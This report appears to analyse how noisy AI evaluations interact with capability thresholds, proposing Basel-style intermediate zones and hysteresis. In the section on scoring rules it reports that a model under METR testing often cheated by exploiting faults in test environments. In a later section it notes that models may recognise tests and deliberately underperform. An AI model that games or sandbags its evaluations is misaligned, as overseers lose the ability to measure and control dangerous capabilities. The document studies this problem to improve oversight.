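# Graduated zones and hysteresis instead of single cutoffs for AI capability thresholds

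## Why is a single cutoff a problem when test results are noisy?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which extra requirements apply to the model or its developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that require stronger security and tighter release controls for models that reach a threshold.

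Structured tests of what an AI model can do are usually called evaluations, and they end in a score or a judgement. The same model will often do a little better or worse when tested again, so a rule that imposes heavy duties at one exact score will sometimes impose or lift them by chance. Regulators in other fields address this problem with intermediate zones, which are bands of scores that count as inconclusive, and with hysteresis, which sets one condition for entering a status and a different one for leaving it.

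### Compute, capability and risk

Some AI thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Counting operations is fairly easy, and a developer can do it early. But the count is a poor measure of what the finished model can do, and it gets worse as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

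The risk threshold, at the other end, is a limit on the probability and severity of harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI lacks the records that support such a number in aviation. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds when deciding where to set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for actual decisions. Capability is a better indicator of danger than the amount of computing used, and it is easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type in company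 frameworks but does not specify how to determine whether a model has crossed one.

Crossing a capability threshold can impose expensive duties on a developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each field the company tracks. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must have security controls in place, and must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. These details may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

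Outside experts want broadly similar consequences. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 of them for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Respondents agreed that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add mitigations (1.23) and notify its board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). They also supported a pause if the company cannot put adequate mitigations in place (0.83).

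### The ability, the test and the score

A dangerous ability, the evaluation used to estimate it, and the score at which a duty begins are different things that are easily confused. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology as meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that lets people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. That definition doesn't include a score, and the company's evaluations only "indicate" when a model may have reached the threshold.

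Turning a written threshold into a number takes several decisions. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made them in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined a non-expert, which for chemistry meant someone with at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field. They also set the smallest attack that would count (100 casualties) and chose a search engine without the model as the comparison. Expert graders then scored the participants' plans, and a statistical rule determined whether the model had made a material difference. The study found instructions of expert quality across the domains by one measure, but only the radiological domain met the threshold for material improvement over public tools. Both results bear on the same broad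 concern, yet a regulator who based a duty on the first measure would have acted in cases where a regulator using the second would not.

Thresholds for cyberattacks are also loosely defined. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing the model alone or the model as used by a skilled attacker.

A rule with a single cutoff has no category for cases where test results leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after testing Astra, then an unreleased model, the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification.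 OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security while testing continued. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold.

### A test of 100 tasks

A small example makes the problem countable. Take a test of 100 independent tasks with a cutoff at 60 successes. A model that solves 60 or more takes on the full duties, and a model that solves 59 or fewer takes on none. Every model has a true success rate *p*, the share it would solve if the testing could go on for ever, and suppose that a true rate of 60% marks the dangerous level. Nobody ever observes *p*. The tester sees only the number of successes, *X*, and the chance of reaching the cutoff follows from the binomial distribution:

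P(X ≥ 60) = the sum, for k from 60 to 100, of C(100, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(100 − k)

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks the model solves, and the rest of each term is the probability of any one such pattern. For a model with a true rate of 55%, the average score is 55 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 tasks. The cutoff is therefore only one standard deviation above the model's average. The sum is about 0.18, so the model is placed in the full-duty class about 18% of the time although it is below the dangerous level.

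If two parties, such as the developer and a government institute, each test that model once, they will disagree when exactly one of them gets a score of 60 or more. Either party could be the one that does, so the probability of disagreement is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 30%, even if neither cheats or makes a mistake.

| True success rate | Chance of scoring 60 or more | Chance of a wrong result | Chance that two single tests disagree |
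|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 3% (false alarm) | 6% |
| 55% | 18% | 18% (false alarm) | 30% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% (miss) | 50% |
| 65% | 87% | 13% (miss) | 22% |

A false alarm occurs when the test places a model above the dangerous level but the model is actually below it, as could happen to the 55% model on an unlucky test run. A miss occurs when the test places a model below the dangerous level but the model is actually at or above it. A false alarm burdens the developer and its customers with safeguards the model did not need, while a miss exposes the public to a model that should have had them.

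A single cutoff also creates a cliff effect, in which a very small difference in score causes a large jump in duties. This problem would remain even if everybody accepted the error rates. Scores of 59 and 60 out of a hundred differ by only one task, which is weak evidence of a difference in capability. If a duty like OpenAI's halt on development depended on that task, the developer would have a strong incentive to contest the result, such as by disputing the grading or asking for another run.

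More testing reduces the problem of noisy results near a cutoff but does not remove it. In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) study factory processes that pass if their estimated quality index reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. (A high score is good here, unlike in the AI case.) They prove that when the true value lies exactly on the cutoff, the chance of passing approaches one half as the sample grows. A larger sample does narrow the band of true values around the cutoff where the result is close to a coin toss, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

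In the AI example, going from 100 tasks to 400, with the cutoff at 240, cuts the false-alarm rate of the 55% model from 18% to about 2.5%. But a model with a true rate of 57.5% still has a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Using four times as many tasks halves the range of true rates where false alarms are common, which is well worth doing if tasks take little effort to run, but it doesn't eliminate that range.

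Moving the cutoff does not remove the problem either, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. If the cutoff drops from 60 successes to 55, the chance of missing a model with a true rate of 65% falls from 13% to less than 2%, but the chance of falsely flagging a model with a true rate of 55% rises from 18% to about 54%. A regulator who fears misses far more than false alarms may gladly accept that trade.

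The binomial formula also assumes that both parties run the same test in the same way. Real evaluations often differ in ways the formula leaves out, such as one party giving the model better tools or more computing time, and these differences also change the scores.

### An intermediate zone and hysteresis

An intermediate zone is a range of scores that a rule treats as inconclusive. A score inside the zone leads to scrutiny or a retest, and only a score above it triggers the full duties. In the example, the zone might run from 55 to 64 successes, so that only 65 or more would impose the full duties at once. The 55% model would then produce an outright false alarm about 3% of the time instead of 18%. The zone prevents a single lucky or unlucky run from settling the matter when the score is close, but it replaces one cutoff with two edges, whose positions need a separate calculation.

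An intermediate zone is different from an extra tier. Koessler and colleagues describe how many industries set two risk limits and require operators between them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That middle tier is for activities whose risk is actually moderate, whereas an intermediate zone is for models whose level nobody yet knows. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are also ordinary tiers, and noise in the test results can put a model on the wrong side of either threshold. Adding tiers does not account for this uncertainty, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported thresholds that do (1.38) more strongly than they supported having several tiers of capability threshold (0.90).

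Under a single cutoff, noisy results can switch a model's status back and forth as developers update and retest it. A model with a true rate of 60% would keep the same status through four tests only about 13% of the time, so developers would often add and remove safeguards even though the true rate had not changed. Hysteresis reduces this switching by setting different conditions for entry and exit, so that a model's present status depends on its past status. The entry threshold is the result that imposes a duty, and the exit threshold is the lower or longer-lasting result that lifts it. If 60 successes impose the duties and only a score below 50 lifts them, the same model, once inside, has about a 2% chance of dropping out at any one test, compared with 46% under the single cutoff. Hysteresis does not prevent a wrong first entry, and it makes one last longer.

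### What a single cutoff has going for it

A single cutoff still has serious advantages, because it is easy to understand and a developer can plan around it months ahead. Simplicity was part of OpenAI's aim when it revised its framework in 2025. The company described the change as streamlining its levels into two clear thresholds, each with specific commitments.

A fixed cutoff is also hard to bargain over. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a risk threshold set in advance guards against this. The same argument applies to capability scores, and it counts against an intermediate zone, because a company with a launch date would want to argue about an "inconclusive" result. Respondents to the survey shared the worry, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds drew the second-highest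 agreement of all 98 (1.54).

External verification is a weaker argument for a single cutoff than it first appears, even though the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds received the highest agreement in the survey (1.56). In the public consultation that ran alongside the survey, people who praised a threshold as simple, objective and externally verifiable were talking about training compute, which can be verified by checking a count. An outsider can easily see that a capability score of 61 is above a cutoff of 60, but checking that the 61 was right means running the test again, and for the 55% model a second run contradicts the first about 30% of the time.

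Even a compute threshold, which is predictable, can become outdated. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

How much of a problem a single cutoff causes depends on how close models' true success rates are to it. A model with a true rate of 40% would reach 60 successes less than once in 10,000 tests, so a zone would add paperwork with no benefit. But developers keep building stronger models, and as true rates rise from 40% to 80%, one model may well land near the cutoff. How close it must be for a single cutoff to cause problems, whether two points or twenty, depends on how noisy real evaluations are.

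## How far apart can two evaluations of the same model be?

Two evaluations of the same model can differ by a point or two out of a hundred, or by more than eighty. Small gaps are often due to chance, while very large ones usually come from differences in how the testers set up or scored the test. An intermediate zone works much better for handling chance variation than for handling differences in method.

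Laboratory scientists separate these problems by measuring repeatability, the agreement between repeated tests by one laboratory, and reproducibility, the agreement between tests by different laboratories. If one laboratory's results scatter, the cause is random error, which averages out over many runs. If each laboratory gets steady results but the two sets differ, the cause is a systematic difference, which shifts every run in the same direction and can't be removed by averaging.

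| Source of disagreement | Do more runs of the same tasks reduce it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the model's answers | Yes | More tasks |
| Choice of tasks | No | More tasks |
| Test software and computing budget | No | Matching the settings |
| Elicitation effort | No | Agreeing on the effort in advance |
| Scoring rules | No | Agreeing on the rules in advance |
| Faulty tasks | No | Repairing the tasks and scoring again |
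| A model that recognises the test | No | Tests that look more like real use |

### Chance in the answers and in the tasks

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, using three models and two sets of supporting software. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some of this variation remained even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness in word choice.

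The choice of tasks also affects the score by chance. The model would have scored slightly higher or lower on another hundred equally suitable tasks, and rerunning the original hundred can't correct for that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers "prediction noise" and the variation between possible sets of tasks "data noise". The total variance is their sum.

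Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of noise for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. For N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is:

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance in the model's chance of success from one problem to another, and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only μ_w / R, so even an unlimited number would leave σ_b² / N. That term made up most of the total in this test, because on about 80% of problems a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Adding problems is more effective because a larger N shrinks both terms. These figures come from one benchmark at a low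 temperature, and reruns would help more at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

In the earlier example of a 100-task test with a cutoff at 60, two single tests of a model with a true success rate of 55% disagreed about 30% of the time when each party drew its own tasks. For the median model in the study by Zhou and colleagues, only about a quarter of the variance in a single run came from the model's answers. If the same were true here, two parties who used the *same* 100 tasks would disagree only about 15% of the time. Each party's false-alarm rate would still be 18%. They would agree more often because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would affect both scores, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appeared that the score was right.

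Using the same tasks helps more when comparing two models to see which is better, because similar models tend to do badly on the same tasks. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging over repeated answers, lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes developers making this kind of comparison to show that a new model is no more capable than one they have already judged safe. A capability threshold set at an absolute level of ability doesn't get this benefit unless the regulator restates it relative to a reference model.

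METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a duty began at eight hours, this result could not show whether the model had reached the threshold.

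In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) attributes such wide intervals mainly to the small number of tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and the choice of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public. A handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for almost all of that drop.

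METR (2026) made its intervals for recent models much tighter by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubling the number lasting eight hours or more. Some models' estimates also changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. New testing software had only a small effect. But the larger suite was soon too limited for the newest models as well. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

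Results from studies of how much AI helps people also depend by chance on who takes part. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from three leading companies. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

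So few people finished that the main comparison could show very little. The researchers therefore pooled the data from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. A regulator whose threshold was, say, a 1.5-fold increase would have learned almost nothing about which side these models were on. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but this one already required 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. (The models dated from mid-2025, so the estimate says little about current ones.)

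### Software, computing budget and elicitation

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which AI agents write and run programs, did not match the official leaderboard, although neither party had made a scoring error. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's system shut down a task as soon as the agent exceeded its memory allowance, while the leaderboard's system let agents exceed it briefly.

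The company then ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's limits to no limits. Scores at the highest and lowest settings differed by 6 percentage points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and scores did not change by more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before, for example by installing large software packages, so the generous settings made the test easier. A similar experiment on SWE-bench found that scores differed by only 1.54 points between the benchmark's normal memory and five times as much.

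The harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between steps, can produce much larger gaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

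The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
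| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points under the standard harness, but by about 3 under the Provider Adapter. A tester who varied only the effort would therefore draw opposite conclusions about its importance depending on the harness.

OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger increase in its own runs of Astra.

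Readers can easily miss this kind of difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and treats performance with a company's own tools as a separate question. For a dangerous ability, performance with those tools probably matters more, because a capable attacker will not choose the weaker software. Low elicitation effort leads evaluators to miss dangerous abilities, but there is no upper limit to the effort, since somebody can always write better tools or spend more on computing. A usable rule has to specify how much effort is enough, because otherwise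 two careful laboratories will choose different amounts.

Even a routine evaluation involves many such choices. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, where its staff select the supporting software and correct spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger set six times, check whether the model had enough computing budget, and review suspicious attempts by hand. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Another laboratory could follow the same steps but choose different software at the practice stage, and its scores could consistently differ from METR's as a result.

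### Scoring rules

Different scoring rules can produce very different results from the same attempts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. Following its usual practice, METR (2026) counted these attempts as failures and estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

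The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. Repeating the test under each rule would make each estimate more precise, but would not make the three agree. It is also unclear which rule a regulator should use. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the assigned work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But finding a fault in a test environment takes skill, and a regulator concerned about hacking might not want to score that skill as zero. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress when it judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

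Smaller choices in the analysis also change results. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates success to task length. It found that other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered them by up to 20%. In the biology trial, 68.8% of people with AI and 55.3% of those without it succeeded at growing cells, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues counted only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

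### Faulty tasks and models that recognise a test

Some tasks have unclear instructions or an automatic grader that rejects correct answers. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight more, including two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems and two whose solutions had become public. Such faults can lead two laboratories to different scores if they use different versions of a test, or to the same wrong score if they both use the same faulty version.

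Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show which results remain comparable. If the tasks or the agent's computing resources change, testers must run the model again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the existing attempts, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid. A capability threshold tied to a benchmark would need a similar rule, because otherwise fixing a task could change a model's status even though the model hasn't changed.

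A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. More runs would not solve this problem, because a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test may get the same low score in every laboratory, making the results look both repeatable and reproducible.

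### What an intermediate zone can absorb

An intermediate zone works well for random error because its designer can estimate how far scores scatter and set the width to match. A systematic difference is harder to handle, even when it is small. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on 100 tasks each, drawn separately, with a single cutoff at 60%. The model's true success rate is 55% under the first laboratory's tight memory limits and 61% under the second's generous ones, a gap of the size Anthropic measured between its extreme settings. The laboratories will disagree on whether the model reaches the cutoff about 58% of the time. With 400 tasks each, they will disagree about 67% of the time, because each measures the success rate under its own conditions more precisely.

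With 100 tasks and an intermediate zone from 55 to 64, the laboratory with generous limits would still place the model above the zone about 24% of the time, compared with 3% for the other laboratory. A somewhat wider zone could allow for a gap of six points. But a zone wide enough for the 36 points between Astra's two scores at maximum effort would cover more than a third of the scale, and many models would never get a clear result.

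Before comparing scores, the parties therefore have to agree on the version of the tasks, the harness, the computing budget, the elicitation effort and the treatment of cheating. They don't need identical equipment. Anthropic recommends choosing resource limits within a range where scores differ by no more than noise, which on Terminal-Bench 2.0 extended to about three times the specified resources. The zone can be made wide enough to cover a difference that small. To check for larger differences, both laboratories could test an older model whose status nobody disputes, using the same tasks and enough runs to average out the chance in its answers. If their scores still differed by several points, they would know that the method was the cause, and could look for the discrepancy before they had to evaluate a disputed model.

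## How do the Basel Committee's three backtesting zones work?

Bank supervisors have used an intermediate zone since the 1990s to deal with noisy test results. They count the days in a year on which a bank lost more than its own estimates allowed for. A bank with up to four such days is in the green zone and faces no consequences. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where its capital requirement rises unless it can show that its estimates were sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the requirement rises almost automatically.

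The zones come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes common standards for national regulators to adopt.

### Value-at-risk and backtesting

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, money of its own that can absorb losses. The Committee's 1996 rules let a bank work out how much it needs with its own risk model. The model produces a value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is €10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. The supervisor multiplies VaR by a set number, originally 3, to get the capital requirement.

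This arrangement gives the bank a reason to report a low VaR, because a lower figure means less capital. Backtesting guards against this. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the bank compares each day's VaR with the profit or loss that followed, and records an exception if the loss was greater than VaR. The capital requirement uses losses over ten days, but the backtest uses one-day losses because a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days.

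A risk model counts as accurate if its true coverage is 99%, meaning that losses stay within VaR on 99% of days in the long run. Such a model averages 2.5 exceptions a year. But true coverage, like an AI model's true success rate, is unknown, so the supervisor has to rely on the number of exceptions.

### The zones and the penalties

The Committee set an increase in the multiplier for each count. The last column gives the current schedule from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which renames the yellow zone amber.

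| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Increase in 1996 | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The base has changed, but the penalties are almost the same proportion of it. Five exceptions still add 13% to the requirement, and ten still add a third.

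The Committee based the increases on how much larger VaR would have to be to restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%. If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 13% larger than the 98% loss, and 13% of 3 is about 0.40. The same calculation for six to ten exceptions gives 0.53, 0.65, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99, which is close to the published schedule. The Committee adds that real markets have more extreme losses than a normal distribution, and that this concern influenced the increments. That influence is hard to see, because the increments are no higher than the normal distribution implies, except by rounding.

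Going from four exceptions to five adds 0.40 to the capital multiplier, far more than the 0.10 or 0.15 that each later exception adds. The multiplier therefore rises gradually within the yellow zone but still has a small jump at the zone's lower edge.

The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution, as in the earlier example of a 100-task AI test. The yellow zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate risk model would produce that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. That number is five, for which the probability is 95.88%. The red zone begins at ten exceptions, where the probability reaches 99.99%.

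Under this definition, an accurate risk model leaves the green zone in 10.8% of years, although the definition seems to imply a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The difference arises because the 95.88% includes years with exactly five exceptions, which are already yellow. If the yellow zone had started at six exceptions, the false-alarm rate would have been 4.1%.

### Why the Committee rejected a single threshold

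The Committee calculated how often risk models of different quality would pass or fail at every possible threshold. With a single threshold at five exceptions, an accurate model fails 10.8% of the time, while a model with 98% coverage passes 43.9% of the time and one with 97% coverage passes 12.8%. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the accurate model's failure rate to 1.4%, but raises the other two models' pass rates to 76.4% and 37.5%. Lowering it to three cuts those pass rates to 12.2% and 1.9%, but the accurate model then fails 45.7% of the time.

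The Basel Committee said it used zones because no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low. This reason is purely statistical, and the 1996 document does not argue that a single threshold would cause too large a jump in capital.

Grouping the Committee's probabilities by zone shows where each kind of risk model ends up:

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
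| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate risk model has five or more exceptions, enough to leave the green zone, about one year in nine. A single threshold at five would treat all of those years as failures. With three zones, the model almost always lands in yellow in those years, where the bank can contest the penalty, and it reaches red only about once in 4,000 years of testing. The zones don't make the exception count any better at separating good risk models from bad ones.

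### How safe is the green zone?

According to the Committee, accepting results in the green zone carries "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". Its figures support this for models with 95% or 96% coverage, which seldom fall in the green zone. The chance is about one in eight at 97% coverage, which is arguably small, but at 98% it is 44%, which is too high to call small.

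The difference between 98% and 99% coverage is large enough to matter, so the claim can't be defended by treating 98% as nearly good enough. Under a normal distribution, a bank with 98% coverage reports a VaR about 12% too low and holds about 12% less capital than it should. At 97%, the shortfall is about 19%. The Committee warns that such small differences in coverage can mean substantial differences in VaR, and calls the wish to tell 97% from 99% "a very real one". The sentence about a small chance still appears in the Basel Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

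Repeating the test helps somewhat. Over three separate years, a bank with 98% coverage would stay in the green zone only about 8% of the time, but an accurate bank would land in the yellow zone at least once about 29% of the time. The quarterly counts add less information than they seem to, because each shares nine months of data with the one before it.

A green result therefore means only that the supervisor has no strong evidence of a problem. The risk model may still be inaccurate, and if a bank had four exceptions every year, its supervisor would have good reason to look more closely.

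### The burden of proof in the yellow zone

Under the 1996 rules, a yellow result creates a presumption that the multiplier will go up, unless the bank can show that the increase is not warranted. The supervisor doesn't have to prove that the risk model is faulty. The Committee did not want the increase to be automatic, since it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", but it also wanted to give banks a reason to improve their models.

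The bank's main evidence is a record of every exception with an explanation. The Basel Committee sorts the explanations into four groups, which lead to different responses:

| Explanation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model is basically unsound | Staff report an overseas office's positions incorrectly | The increase should apply, and the model may need a substantial review |
| The model is imprecise | It leaves out some differences between interest rates | The increase should apply if this bank is more prone to the problem than others |
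| Bad luck or an unusual market | Prices move much more than past data suggested | Some such exceptions are normal, even for an accurate model |
| Trading during the day | A large losing position opens after the bank calculates VaR | The supervisor should consider the increase |

Banks thus have an incentive to blame the market, which weakens the case for a penalty, rather than admit to an error in their own systems, which strengthens it. The supervisor therefore needs evidence that is harder for banks to shape. The Committee suggests separate backtests for parts of the trading business, which can trace a problem to one unit. It also suggests testing at other confidence levels and looking at how far each loss exceeded VaR, because a loss of three times VaR is more worrying than one just above it, even though both add one to the count.

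Whether the presumption is fair depends on how common bad risk models are. Suppose every model has either 99% coverage (accurate) or 98% coverage (bad). A bad model is then about five times as likely as an accurate one to land in the yellow zone (53.1% against 10.8%). If half of all models are bad, 83% of those in the yellow zone will be bad, and the presumption will usually be right. If only one in ten is bad, about 65% of those in the yellow zone will be accurate, so most of the banks that have to defend their models will just have been unlucky. Accurate and bad models are equally common in the yellow zone when about one model in six is bad.

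The red zone leaves much less room for argument. Ten or more exceptions should lead the supervisor to raise the multiplier from 3 to 4, investigate the cause and require the bank to start improving the model immediately. The Committee allowed one exemption, for a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave, and only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". Such a change can cause many exceptions in a short time, and because they share a cause, ten of them are weaker evidence than ten separate failures.

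### What banks did in response

Theory suggested that banks would understate their risk. Lucas (1998), in *Testing backtesting*, modelled a bank that dislikes holding capital and chooses its risk model with the Basel penalties in mind, and found that it usually had a strong incentive to underestimate its VaR. Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, reached the same conclusion and called for much stricter penalties.

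The penalties look weak in a rough calculation that assumes a normal distribution, a supervisor who always applies the schedule, and no other sanctions. An honest bank's multiplier averages 3.05 because it occasionally has an unlucky year. A bank that understates its VaR by 12%, giving 98% coverage, faces an average multiplier of 3.32 but applies it to a smaller VaR. Its capital is 2.93 times its true VaR, about 4% less than the honest bank's. Understating VaR by 29% saves about 9%. Because the multiplier stops at 4, the saving keeps growing with larger understatements, and a bank that reported half its true VaR would hold capital of only twice the true figure. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from the supervisor's power to ban the risk model altogether.

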